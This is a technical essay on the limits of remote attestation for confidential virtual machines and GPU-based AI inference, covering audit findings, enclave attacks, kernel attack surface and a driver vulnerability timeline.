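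Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, who propose a public ledger for the same purpose, say that it deters a dishonest operator by leaving evidence for auditors but does not prevent the attack. This deterrent is useful against a company that fears for its reputation, but it helps a user less once the company has read their prompt.

Even with logging, the user still has to trust the app. Sardar stresses that the verifier belongs to the relying party's TCB. Here the verifier is WhatsApp, Meta's own app, which also handles the prompt before encrypting it. Attestation can therefore protect the user from people with access to Meta's servers, but not from a dishonest version of the app. Users can export the attestation details and have somebody else check them, but a valid report would not show whether the app had also sent the prompt elsewhere.

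When a company attests its own servers, by contrast, its security team chose the software, approved the measurements and owns the data. The company is defending against intruders, thieves and malware, so it mainly wants to know whether each server is still running what the team installed. A match is direct evidence that it is. Birkholz and colleagues add that a verifier can reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises more than one in somebody else's possession, since physical possession makes many attacks possible.

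Relevance is easy to satisfy here because the approver and the relying party want the same thing. It is harder to satisfy if the company worries about its own administrators, one of whom may control the list of approved measurements. It is even harder for an employee who asks the company's internal chatbot about that diagnosis. Even if the company and the employee received identical reports from the same server, the company could be right to rely on the report and the employee wrong to do so.

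### Why it matters that the assumptions are stated

Every security decision rests on assumptions, so relying on them is not a reason to avoid attestation. A user who sends the prompt to an ordinary cloud server also assumes that the code is sound and serves their interests, and must take the operator's word for which code is running. Careful researchers make large assumptions too. Eisoldt and colleagues assume for their analysis that the protected software has no vulnerabilities that could leak data, which grants much of what examination and currency require.

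If an assumption is stated, a reader who disagrees with it knows which part of the analysis to discount. Nobody is responsible for an unstated assumption, and no date is set for reviewing it. Suppose an engineer copies a hash from a vendor's website into a verifier's configuration. The verifier now depends on the vendor's review of the code, but the configuration doesn't mention the review or who carried it out. If the vendor later withdraws that review, nobody is responsible for noticing, and the hash will still match even after the engineer has left.

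Meta's design handles part of this well. Its approvals expire within weeks for the virtual machine's base image and within months for models, unless somebody renews them. But expiry doesn't ensure that an approval is relevant, because renewing it doesn't change whose interests the approver considers. An operator has little reason to ask whether its users need protection from the operator, so the users, or an auditor or regulator acting for them, have to ask.

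## How behaviour can change while the measurement stays the same

Coverage fails if something outside the measured memory affects what the guest does, and persistence fails if somebody takes over the guest after launch. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of failure in attested software.

### Two findings from the WhatsApp audit

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses in Private Processing before launching it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the audit report made public in April 2026, lists 28 issues. Two of the high-severity issues involved data that affected the guest but was not included in any measurement.

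One flaw concerned environment variables, which are named settings that an operating system passes to a program when starting it. Meta's virtual machine read some of them from a disk image supplied by the host. Most such settings are harmless, but one makes Linux load an extra library into a program before the program starts. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have edited the image to use this setting and run their own code in the virtual machine with full administrator rights. Hess and colleagues describe how that code could have replaced the main service with a copy that sent users' messages out through the logs, and the attestation report would still have verified.

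Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables in the file. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The host can still change the file without changing the measurement, but the guest's measured code now checks the contents before using them. For the long term, Hess and colleagues recommended passing no outside data in environment variables.

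The other issue concerned ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They contain data and also small programs that the guest's kernel runs to set up devices, and these programs can read and write memory. A malicious host cannot read the guest's protected memory itself, but it could put a program in a table and have the guest's kernel read that memory.

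The auditors tested this with a harmless table that defined a fake device. When the guest started, its kernel ran the device's setup routine, which wrote a marker value into the guest's memory, where the auditors then found it. A malicious table could have extracted messages or encryption keys. The launch measurement was the same with or without the extra table, because the tables are not part of the guest's initial memory.

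Meta fixed this with a custom bootloader that checks the table from the host against an expected digest, which is included in the launch measurement. If the host changes only the table, the check fails. If it also changes the expected digest, the launch measurement no longer matches.

Trail of Bits' blog post about the audit, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, advises developers to measure every piece of data that a protected machine loads or else treat it as potentially hostile. Meta measured the ACPI table and treated the environment file as hostile. Measuring is stricter, but it only works for data known in advance. Measuring a file that differs between hosts would give every machine its own measurement, so checking the file's contents is often more practical. The relying party then depends on the check having no gaps.

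### Why the host has so many ways in

These weaknesses arose because engineers originally designed virtual machines to protect the host from its guests, so guest software had little reason to check the data it received from the hypervisor. In confidential computing, the guest also needs protection from the host. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) argues that both sides now have to validate everything that crosses between guest and hypervisor, including the channels for virtual disks and network cards. Until they do, the host may be able to attack the guest, however well the processor encrypts the guest's memory.

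The ACPI weakness also affects systems outside Meta. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it on Linux and Windows confidential virtual machines. They also built a defence that confines ACPI programs to safe regions of memory, and evaluated it on 18 real cloud machines. Researchers had presented the attack publicly in 2024, yet Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026) lists it as a vulnerability in Contrast, another confidential-computing product, with a severity of 8.4 out of 10. Contrast's designers had assumed from the start that the attacker controls the host. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposes a Linux kernel change that would stop ACPI programs from reaching any memory the guest has marked as private.

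### The interpreter problem

The guest's kernel acts as an interpreter when it runs a program from an ACPI table. An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions it reads from somewhere else. To run a Python script, for example, the machine loads the Python runtime, which then reads the script and follows its instructions. In the measurement, the runtime may count as the whole program and the script only as data.

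Suppose the hospital's analysis program is a Python script, and the toy machine's kernel measures the Python runtime as the application. R₃ is then the same whether the script calculates the average hospital stay or emails every record to a stranger. The match correctly identifies the runtime, which expert reviewers may have examined for years, but the hospital learns nothing about the script.

Some file loaders are also interpreters. Hess and colleagues noticed that Meta's servers loaded their language models from files in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Meta recorded digests of the model files in a public log, but it planned to show the files' contents only to security partners under confidentiality agreements, who could easily miss code hidden in a model file. Meta has since moved to software that does not load pickle files. Even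 a model file without code affects what the service does, because the same measured program gives different answers with different models.

The natural remedy is to hash the script too and extend the register with that hash before the runtime starts the script. This works if the hospital knows the script in advance. If the script reads a settings file, downloads a plug-in or builds commands from a user's input, each of those needs its own hash or check.

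Some designs measure a policy instead of every file. Eisoldt and colleagues describe how Microsoft does this for confidential containers, which package an application with the files it needs. The processor measures the guest operating system and an agent inside it, and Microsoft links a hash of the customer's policy to the attestation report. The customer then has to trust the agent to enforce that policy. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, the policy is a manifest that lists the participants, their software components and the channels through which data may flow. The manifest is part of the attestation evidence, and nobody can change it while the machine is running. A policy like this can limit the damage from a malicious script by denying it any channel to the outside, even if nobody has read the script.

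### How far up the software cloud attestation reaches

*2cVM* also divides attestation for confidential virtual machines into four levels. Level 1 covers the processor and its security engine, level 2 the platform's firmware, and level 3 the guest's kernel. Level 4 covers everything above the kernel, including system services, language runtimes and applications.

The most basic attestation that customers get in practice mainly covers levels 1 and 2, and only their state at launch. The configuration that Asad and colleagues describe reaches level 3. Virtual TPMs and measured boot can extend the chain to selected programs at level 4, but cloud providers do not always provide evidence about the whole stack. Customers often can see little or none of the code that runs inside their machines.

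The hospital's analysis program is at level 4. If attestation stops at the kernel, the measurement can match no matter which analysis program is running, so the hospital needs another way to find out which program it is sending its records to.

### Taking over a program without changing its code

Even if the measurement covers everything loaded at launch, an attacker may be able to take over the guest while it runs. A common way is to exploit a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. For example, a program might set aside 100 bytes for a patient's name and copy in whatever arrives without checking its length. A 300-byte "name" would also overwrite the next 200 bytes. These may include a return address, which records where the program should continue after finishing its current task. Whoever sent the long name can then choose what the program does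 next.

Processors can refuse to run instructions from memory reserved for data, so the attacker usually can't run new code by putting it in the name. Instead, the attacker chains together short pieces of the program's existing code in an order its developers never intended, a technique called return-oriented programming.

The launch measurement stays the same. New hashes of the program's code would also match, even if the verifier had the machine compute one every second, because the attacker has changed only data, specifically the addresses that determine which piece of code runs next.

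### What happened to Intel's enclaves

The most direct evidence about such attacks on attested code comes from SGX, the older Intel technology, which protects part of a program in an isolated region of memory called an enclave. Enclaves should be easier to secure than virtual machines because their trusted computing base (TCB) can be far smaller.

In *Hacking in Darkness* (2017), Lee, Jang and colleagues investigated what an attacker could do with one memory-safety flaw in an enclave. They added a flaw to the remote attestation example that Intel supplies to developers and ran it on real SGX hardware. They assumed that the enclave's code was encrypted, so the attacker had never seen it. They located usable pieces of this code by observing from outside how the enclave reacted to different inputs. Their attack, Dark-ROP, could then copy the enclave's code, data and encryption keys into ordinary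 memory.

Dark-ROP also defeated remote attestation. The attackers could run a modified copy of the enclave's program outside the protected memory and use the real enclave only for operations that need the hardware, such as producing reports. When a remote server requested evidence, the real enclave produced a correct report tied to a connection key that the attackers had chosen. The server would then set up its encrypted connection with the attackers. Tying the report to the connection normally prevents this interception, but it relies on the measured code to supply the right key, so a failure of persistence can cause a failure of genuineness.

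Lee and colleagues had planted the flaw themselves, and their attack needed control of the operating system and an enclave memory layout that stayed the same after each crash. Other researchers responded with SGX-Shield, which randomises the layout every time an enclave starts. However, Biondo, Conti and colleagues (2018) found in *The Guard's Dilemma* that SGX-Shield left some code in a predictable place. This code handles calls between an enclave and the program around it, and it comes from Intel's development kit, which almost all real enclaves used. An attacker with a copy of the enclave's program and a suitable flaw to exploit could use this code to take over the enclave without crashing it or controlling the operating system.

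Neither study showed that published enclaves contained such flaws. *TeeRex* (Cloosters, Rodler and Davi, 2020) describes a tool that looks for them. The tool uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values and works out which inputs would lead down each path, so it can check many possible inputs at once for any that would let the host overwrite the enclave's memory or redirect its code.

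Cloosters and his co-authors analysed seven publicly available enclaves and found vulnerabilities in six. They built a working exploit for each of the six that controlled which instruction the enclave ran next. Two of the vulnerable enclaves were fingerprint drivers for laptops from well-known brands. The others were an Intel example, a WolfSSL example, a sample program originally from Baidu, and TaLoS, an open-source project for protecting web servers' encrypted connections. All the developers acknowledged the flaws, and all but one produced fixes.

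Six out of seven is not a good estimate of the share of enclaves in use that were vulnerable, because the researchers had trouble finding enclaves to test and three of the six were demonstration code. But developers learn from demonstration code, and the fingerprint drivers were real products.

The exception was the enclave that the messaging app Signal used to find which of a user's contacts were also on Signal. Cloosters and his co-authors noted that its interface was comparatively small and simple, with seven functions that the host could call, against 207 for TaLoS. But the Intel example had only six and was also vulnerable, so a small interface was not enough by itself. The Baidu sample used Rust, a language designed to prevent memory-safety flaws, but it was still vulnerable because it accepted memory addresses from the host and checked them incorrectly. Its developers fixed this by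 giving the host identifiers instead, which the enclave looks up in its own table.

Later work found many more flaws. *SGXFuzz* (Cloosters, Willbold et al., 2022) tested 30 enclaves with large numbers of generated inputs and found 79 new bugs and vulnerabilities. According to paluno, a software research institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen, these affected every fingerprint driver and cryptocurrency wallet in the test. An attacker could have read biometric data or emptied the wallets. *STELLA* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2022) searched for code that leaks private data by misusing memory addresses and found 78 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 13 open-source projects.

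These counts don't carry over directly to confidential virtual machines, which have a different boundary with the host and contain far more code. But the attacks work on the same principle there, and a guest can be exposed even if its own software has no flaws. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues exploited a flaw in AMD's Zen processors to manipulate a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, which determines where a program looks for its return addresses.

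### Measuring files after launch

Measurement can continue after launch with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before a program runs, IMA hashes its file and records the hash in a TPM register and a log, as in measured boot. A verifier that replays the log can see that a guest started an unfamiliar program three weeks after launch. With suitable settings, IMA would probably have recorded the hostile library in the WhatsApp finding as an unknown file. It would have missed the ACPI program, because the guest's kernel runs that program from a table in memory.

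IMA also misses return-oriented programming, because it hashes a file when the system invokes it but not memory that changes afterwards. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheats in Linux games, excludes attacks that inject code into a running process for the same reason, and its experiments confirmed this limit. The guest's kernel does the hashing, so, as in the toy machine, an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify later entries. IMA also requires the verifier to have a reference value for every program and library that the guest might legitimately load. Haldar and colleagues described the problem of such lists becoming outdated, and IMA makes the lists much longer.

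Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, try to move the decision about which code may run out of the guest's kernel. AMD's processors let a confidential virtual machine divide itself into privilege levels, and PS-UIE puts a small monitor at the highest level, above Linux. Before Linux makes code from a file executable, it must send a request to the monitor. The monitor hashes the code, looks up the hash in a signed policy and allows or refuses the request. It records each decision in a log that a remote verifier can check.

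The extra checks make programs start more slowly. With enforcement on, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long to start as without PS-UIE, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. Loading a single shared library took between 1.7 and 3.3 times as long. A faster mode reduces some of these delays by rejecting unlisted code early, but approved code still needs the full check. The delay would hardly matter on a server that starts one program and runs it for weeks, but it might on a system that constantly launches short-lived programs.

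PS-UIE would catch an unapproved library, but it has gaps of its own:

- It covers programs and libraries in Linux's standard executable format. A Python script is an ordinary data file that never needs permission to execute, so the monitor approves the Python runtime and never sees the script.
- Return-oriented programming uses code that the monitor has already approved, so it triggers no new request.
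- Mao and Chang assume that the Linux kernel faithfully forwards each request. An attacker who controlled the kernel could avoid the monitor by not asking it.

PS-UIE also does not allow memory to be executable unless it is backed by a file. This blocks a common way of injecting code, but it also interferes with just-in-time compilers, which speed up many language runtimes by generating code while a program runs. The prototype added about 4,100 lines of code to the guest's kernel and 2,500 to the privileged layer above it, and the relying party has to trust this added code too.

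### Measuring the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation comes closer to detecting return-oriented programming, because it records the order in which code runs. *HPCCFA* (2026) explains that one component traces the program's path and a trusted component checks whether the trace matches the expected path. If a function should only ever return to one of two places and the trace shows a return to a third, something has gone wrong. A related technique, control-flow integrity, tries to block such a jump when it happens, whereas attestation only provides evidence of it, perhaps after the secret has left the machine.

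*Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves* (2022) applied a similar idea to enclaves. Its system, SgxMonitor, models an enclave's normal behaviour in advance and compares the running enclave with that model. In tests that included four real applications, the model covered 96% of the code and the system raised no false alarms. Its stated purpose is to help investigators reconstruct an attack, which is useful for repairing the enclave but doesn't retrieve stolen data.

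Detailed traces take a lot of storage because programs make so many jumps. As an illustration, if a server made 100 million jumps a second and each took 8 bytes to record, the trace would grow by 800 megabytes a second. This is probably why much of the research concerns small devices. *ENOLA* (2025), for example, is a design for microcontrollers, the simple chips inside appliances and sensors. HPCCFA instead uses counters that processors already have for measuring performance. *WarpGuard* (2026) is an early attempt to extend control-flow attestation to programs that run partly on a GPU, as a confidential language model does.

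Even a perfect record of a program's path would miss some attacks. Cloosters, Rodler and Davi point out that an attacker can corrupt the data a program uses to make decisions while keeping every jump within the paths its code allows. Suppose the hospital's program stores a 1 for administrators and a 0 for everyone else. An attacker who changes a 0 to a 1 gets access to all the records, and the program follows the same path as it would for a real administrator.

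The expected path also normally comes from the program itself. If the analysis program's code sends a copy of each record to the program's maker, that step is part of the expected path, and a verifier would report a problem only if the program skipped it.

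## How much code a confidential GPU machine asks its user to trust

A user who asks a language model about a psychiatric diagnosis relies on much more code than the server program that handles the prompt. The privileged software underneath that program can also read the prompt, so all of it is part of the trusted computing base (TCB). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists most of the software on one confidential GPU machine, which has Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The paper is about speed and takes the machine's security as given.

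### The layers

| Layer | Example | Is the source public? | Which measurement covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | TDX module 2.0.14 | Partly | The processor's own report |
| Guest firmware | OVMF 2025.02 | Yes, but a cloud provider may use its own version | The virtual machine's launch measurement |
| Bootloader | Optional, since the firmware can start Linux directly | Usually | The virtual machine's boot measurements |
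| Linux kernel | 7.0.9 | Yes | The virtual machine's launch or boot measurements |
| GPU kernel driver | NVIDIA 595.71.05, open version | Yes | The virtual machine's measurements, if they extend to kernel modules |
| GPU firmware | Partly stored on the GPU, partly shipped with the driver | No | The GPU's report |
| CUDA libraries, which programs use to run work on the GPU | CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | No | The virtual machine's measurements, if they extend to the disk |
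| Inference server, which runs the model | SGLang 0.5.13 or vLLM 0.22 | Yes | The virtual machine's measurements, if they extend to the disk |

The machine also runs a hypervisor, QEMU, which the table omits because the processor keeps it out of the guest's memory. Linux is by far the largest of the layers with public source, at about 30 million lines of code. NVIDIA distributes the GPU firmware and the CUDA libraries only as binaries, so outsiders cannot count their lines.

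The GPU kernel driver has the full privileges of the Linux kernel, but it is a separate module, which Linux typically loads from disk after starting. A launch measurement that covers the kernel and its command line can therefore match regardless of which driver version the guest later loads. Kleen and Reshetova, in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, recommend a kernel that checks module signatures, and the measured command line can enforce this. But a signature check accepts every driver signed with the right key, which may include old versions with known flaws. To tie the measurement to one version, the image's designers have to put the driver in the small file system that the launch measurement covers, or extend the chain of measurements to the disk.

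### What the GPU's own report covers

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100, the first generation of GPU with this protection. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU. When the machine starts, the driver in the guest hands the GPU several firmware files, and a security processor inside the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on them before running them. The GPU then derives an attestation key from the secret key and measurements of this firmware, and uses the attestation key to sign its report.

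The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component, such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses these identifiers to download reference values from NVIDIA, then compares those values with the hashes. NVIDIA makes the chip, writes the firmware and supplies the reference values, so a match shows only that the GPU is running what NVIDIA released.

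The GPU can't measure the driver, because the driver runs in the guest's private memory, which the H100 can't access. The driver's entry in the GPU's report is a version identifier, not a hash of the running code. Someone who altered the driver but gave the GPU genuine firmware could expect the report to match.

The GPU's report does not measure the driver, which is a serious gap if nothing else does. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive from it all 44 keys that protect traffic between the guest and the GPU, so an altered driver would have all of them. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the whole virtual machine as part of the TCB, and note that compromising it also undermines the GPU's protection. The GPU's report is useful only alongside a measurement of the guest that includes the driver. The report also omits the CUDA libraries and the inference server, which run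 on the main processor.

### What outsiders could learn about the closed parts

Gu and colleagues investigated whether the GPU's protection works as NVIDIA describes it, though much of the system was closed to them. NVIDIA's public documents show the GPU's security processors in diagrams but mostly don't explain what each one does. The researchers added logging to the open drivers. For the closed CUDA code, they replaced the encryption library it uses with a modified copy that recorded each call. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. The tests used a single H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

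One test measured how much of the GPU the host could still see. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window. The researchers read this window 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with the protection off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value. No public documentation describes what each register does, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving these readable was harmless, and they called on NVIDIA to explain.

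Most of their work concerned data on its way between the guest and the GPU. This data passes through a staging buffer, a region of memory that the host can read and write, so the sender has to encrypt or sign whatever it puts there. Gu and colleagues identified six paths that use such buffers and found at least a minor exposure on five:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers or the pointers that show which command is next. A hostile host could follow the guest's activity, and by changing the pointers it might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The host can also find these structures easily. The table that lists their addresses begins with its own address, so the host only has to scan memory for a page that starts with its own location.
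- Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so somebody timing them could learn something about their size.
- When the GPU logs a memory fault, it encrypts the details, but the host can see that a fault has occurred. The researchers rated this risk as low.
- The channel that sets up the shared address space between processor and GPU has unprotected queues. An attacker might redirect the GPU to other commands, but the GPU checks signatures on the commands and should reject forged ones.
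- The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, so the host can read them but not alter them. The signal that reports completion is unprotected, and the host could tamper with it.

Gu and colleagues did not obtain a prompt or a model's weights through any of these findings. However, prompts and weights travel on the sixth path, which the closed CUDA software controls. The researchers could see that this software fetched encryption keys, but not everything it did with them, so they listed what it ought to protect and marked its security as unknown. They reported all their security findings to NVIDIA.

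The results cover only the H100. At the time, NVIDIA's software for using several H100s in one confidential virtual machine encrypted the traffic between the processor and each GPU, but left the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. On the newer B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested, those links are encrypted too. A large model usually needs several GPUs, so a user should find out which GPU generation the service uses.

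### The size of the kernel and its record of flaws

Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source code, but it is very long. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, a blog post by sk, reports the results of running four counting tools on the same copy of a test release from June 2026. The most widely used, cloc, found 30.5 million lines of code, or 40.4 million with comments and blank lines. Another, tokei, gave higher counts of 32.4 million and 42.6 million, mainly because cloc skips a format that describes hardware. The headline figure of 43 million includes every line of every file, even documentation. The previous release, Linux 7.1, was about 1.3% smaller, or roughly 30 million lines of code by cloc's method.

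Developers are also finding kernel flaws faster than they used to. Before the Kernel Recipes conference in 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, shared a graph of the CVEs fixed in each release. From this graph, TechSpot (2026) estimated about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from 7.0, and more than 1,500 at 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* used the same graph to estimate roughly 1,200 at 7.0 and nearly 2,000 at 7.2. By either estimate, the number at least tripled between 6.19 and 7.2. A release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so this is a rise from about 7 CVEs a day to more than 20.

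AI tools found most of the recent flaws, according to TechSpot. Linux Magazine points out that the graph counts flaws when they are found, and that some may have been in the code for years. Kroah-Hartman made the same point in a reply to bagder, a developer of the download tool curl, saying that the kernel's developers are fixing old flaws and that the data on when each flaw entered the code do not show them adding more. This is reassuring about the developers, but it also means that a machine that attested an older kernel in 2024 was running code with many of the flaws that people found in 2026, even though its measurement matched.

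The raw counts overstate the danger, though, because the kernel project assigns CVEs very freely. It reasons that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so it gives a CVE number to any bug fix that might matter to security. The project took over assigning kernel CVEs in February 2024. *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (Coopersmith, 2024) relays a warning in the project's documentation to expect a "seemingly large number" of them. Kroah-Hartman, quoted by LinuxBot on the linux.org forum, said the project was the world's largest issuer of CVEs in 2025.

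That policy has drawn criticism. After the project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours in July 2026, security researcher Peter Gutmann joked that they might be one security problem and 432 corrected typos, and complained that nobody could tell which ones mattered without analysing them all. Meissner (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, replied for the Linux distributor SUSE that such volumes were not new and that the company had automated much of its work to handle them. TechSpot adds that the vast majority of the documented CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

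### From the source tree to a running guest

Another objection is that a cloud guest never runs most of the kernel. *Zahlen, bitte! Linux* (Leemhuis, 2025) gives figures for a rough estimate of how much it does run. Linux 6.13 had 39.8 million lines, including comments, blank lines and documentation. About 25 million of these were drivers. Another 4.4 million were for particular processor types, but only 493,010 of those were for the x86 family that Intel and AMD make. A virtual machine with an ordinary Debian desktop loaded just over 100 of the 4,000 available modules, or about 2.5%.

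We can convert this to a line count by assuming that the loaded drivers are of average size and that between a quarter and a half of the rest of the tree ends up in the running kernel. Both are guesses. The rest of the tree includes code that every guest needs, such as the scheduler and the memory manager, and documentation and test programs that guests don't run.

| Part of the tree | Lines in the source | Lines in a running guest |
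|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 25 million | 0.6 million |
| Code for particular processors | 4.4 million | 0.5 million |
| Everything else | 10.4 million | 2.6 to 5.2 million |
| Total | 39.8 million | 3.7 to 6.3 million |

About three-quarters of the lines are code, so a guest runs roughly 3 to 5 million lines of kernel code. The objection is largely right, since around nine-tenths of the tree is irrelevant. For example, the largest driver in Linux, at 6.35 million lines, is for AMD's graphics chips, and a machine with an NVIDIA GPU never loads it. A carefully trimmed guest could run less code than this estimate, but NVIDIA's driver is not in the Linux tree, so its code must be added to the total.

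The same proportion gives a rough idea of how many CVEs matter. If flaws were spread evenly over the tree, 140 to 240 of the 1,500 CVEs per release would be in code that the guest runs. If only one in a hundred of those were serious and within an attacker's reach, there would still be one or two in every release, or about ten a year. The true number could be far lower, because AI tools have found many flaws in old drivers that nobody uses, but one serious flaw within reach is enough for an attacker.

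Code that is not running can also matter, because many modules remain on the disk and an attacker who already controls a program in the guest may be able to make Linux load a vulnerable one. Leemhuis notes that running a single command after startup prevents Linux from loading any more modules. This would suit an inference server, whose hardware does not change while it is running.

### The code that the host can reach

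The host controls the guest's devices, so when a driver reads from a network card how much data has arrived, a hostile host can return any value. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference compare the guest to a server on an untrusted network.

Distrusting the host changes which flaws matter. Suppose a disk driver crashes or overwrites memory if the disk reports an impossible size. On an ordinary server, this is mostly a reliability problem, because an attacker would have to replace the disk with a malicious one, and a hypervisor that wanted the guest's data could read its memory directly. In a confidential virtual machine, the same flaw may be the host's only way to get at that data. A flaw that only lets the host crash the guest hardly matters, because the host can switch the guest off anyway. A severity rating meant for ordinary servers can therefore be too low or too high for a confidential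 machine, and "low-priority" in a CVE list is less reassuring to this user than it sounds.

Intel has tried to measure how much of the kernel is exposed in this way. Kleen and Reshetova report that device drivers account for more than 95% of the kernel's uses of the interfaces through which the host supplies data. In a kernel based on Linux 5.15, they counted 198 driver startup functions with 5,198 places that could take in malicious data. According to Intel's slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022), 772 of these places read the settings by which devices identify themselves, 91 read special processor registers or the interrupt controller, and the other 4,335 or so read from device memory and ports.

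Intel's main remedy is to switch code off with a device filter that blocks every driver not on a short list. *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy* says that by default the list has four drivers, for virtual devices that provide a network card, a console, a disk and file sharing. A blocked driver's startup function can still run, so Intel added filters that restrict which ports and device settings it can read.

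Even after this trimming, Reshetova and colleagues expected "well beyond 1500" places where the guest takes in data from the host. They counted these differently from the 5,198, so the difference between the two numbers does not show how much the trimming removed. If checking each place means reading 50 lines around it, which is a guess, the total is at least 75,000 lines, or about 0.2% of the tree, an amount a determined team could read.

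Intel's team used a program that marks each value from the host and follows it through the kernel's code. In one example, the kernel reads the number of a device's interrupt pin, subtracts one, and passes the result to another function. On real hardware the number is small, but a hostile host can supply any value that fits in a byte. A reviewer has to follow the value and decide whether every use of it is safe. The team also fuzzed the kernel, feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. They fixed or disabled the code that raised concerns.

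It remains uncertain how much code is exposed and whether that code is safe. The marking program mostly cannot detect data that arrives through shared memory, although fuzzing covers some of it. Intel published a list of the places it examined, but not the labels showing which ones it judged safe. Reshetova and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee security. Intel developed the filters in its own version of the kernel and submitted the changes to the main project gradually, so a guest with an ordinary Linux kernel may not have them.

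One kernel command-line option turns off Intel's filter. The guest's firmware measures the command line, so a verifier that knows to look for this option can refuse any guest that started with it.

Measurement helps less with ACPI tables, the hardware descriptions that let the WhatsApp auditors run code in the guest's kernel. On Intel machines, the guest's firmware measures these tables, but Kleen and Reshetova warn that whoever checks the measurement can't be expected to understand how a particular table might open a security hole in Linux. Even a table with no malicious code could expose a flaw in the kernel. Intel's guest accepts only six of more than 55 kinds of table, but one of the six is large and contains a lot of code. The specification leaves a thorough check of that code as future work.

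The short list of approved drivers also leaves out NVIDIA's. The guest's designers have to make an exception to use a GPU, and Kleen and Reshetova say that any driver added needs the same hardening as the others. NVIDIA's driver handles far more kinds of message than a virtual disk driver. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command between the driver and the GPU. The driver also reads queue pointers and headers from memory that the host can change, so it has to check them carefully as untrusted input.

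Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are working on a design in which the GPU reads the guest's private memory directly, over an encrypted link. The first parts reached Linux 6.19 in February 2026. The design would remove the need for the staging buffer, so the host could no longer read or alter data there. But a GPU with faulty or malicious firmware could then read the guest's private memory as well as the data the guest chose to send it, and NVIDIA does not publish the source code for that firmware.

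## Approved versions later found to be vulnerable

Once someone publishes a flaw in approved code, a verifier that was right to accept its measurement would be wrong to keep accepting it. Machines running the code were already unsafe before publication, but accepting the measurement was reasonable because the people who approved the code had no way of knowing about the flaw. Publication does not change the code or its hash, so in the earlier formula it lowers P(good | X) and leaves P(X | match) unchanged. Somebody therefore has to track vulnerability reports for every approved version and update the list when a flaw is found.

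### One driver flaw, from release to removal

On 24 March 2026, NVIDIA released version 595.58.03 of its Linux driver, the first stable version in a new series (UbuntuHandbook, *NVIDIA 595.58.03 Released with Better Wayland & Linux Gaming Support*, 2026). It contained a use-after-free flaw, CVE-2026-24187, in which a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it again. If an attacker has put their own data there in the meantime, the program uses that data as if it were its own. The driver runs with full kernel privileges, so an attacker who exploits the flaw may be able to take over the whole guest.

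The official entry for the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), lists every 595-series driver before 595.71.05 as vulnerable, along with earlier drivers in the 580 and 535 series. It does not record when the flaw entered the code, but the flaw is probably older than the 595 series because all three series share it.

Suppose the operator of a language model service builds an image, A, with driver 595.58.03. The operator puts the driver in the small file system that the launch measurement covers, so the measurement depends on the driver version. Of the dates below, only the operator's are invented.

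| Date in 2026 | Event | Does A's measurement match? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | NVIDIA releases 595.58.03, which has the flaw | A does not exist yet |
| 7 April (invented) | The operator approves A | Yes |
| 28 April | NVIDIA releases 595.71.05, which fixes the flaw | Yes |
| 19 May | NVIDIA discloses the flaw | Yes |
| 2 June (invented) | The operator approves image B, with the fixed driver | Yes |
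| 23 June (invented) | The operator takes A's value off the list | No |

A's measurement matched for 77 days. For the first 21 there was no fix, for the next 21 there was a fix but no public warning, and for the last 35 the flaw was public. The match ended on 23 June only because the list changed. A guest started from A that afternoon would still report the same 48 bytes as in April, and a guest that had started earlier and already held its keys would keep them until somebody shut it down.

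The fix attracted little attention when it came out. UbuntuHandbook headlined its report *NVIDIA 595.71.05 Released with Only A Single Bug-Fix* (2026), referring to a bug that made some programs stop drawing after the computer woke from sleep. NVIDIA's release notes for data-centre customers (2026) listed seven fixes and identified none as a security fix. An operator who read both would have had little reason to update quickly. Attackers had more information, because the open driver's source code is public and they could compare the two versions.

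Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates NVIDIA's disclosure to 19 May. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) counts 15 flaws in the disclosure. The CVE entry followed a week later.

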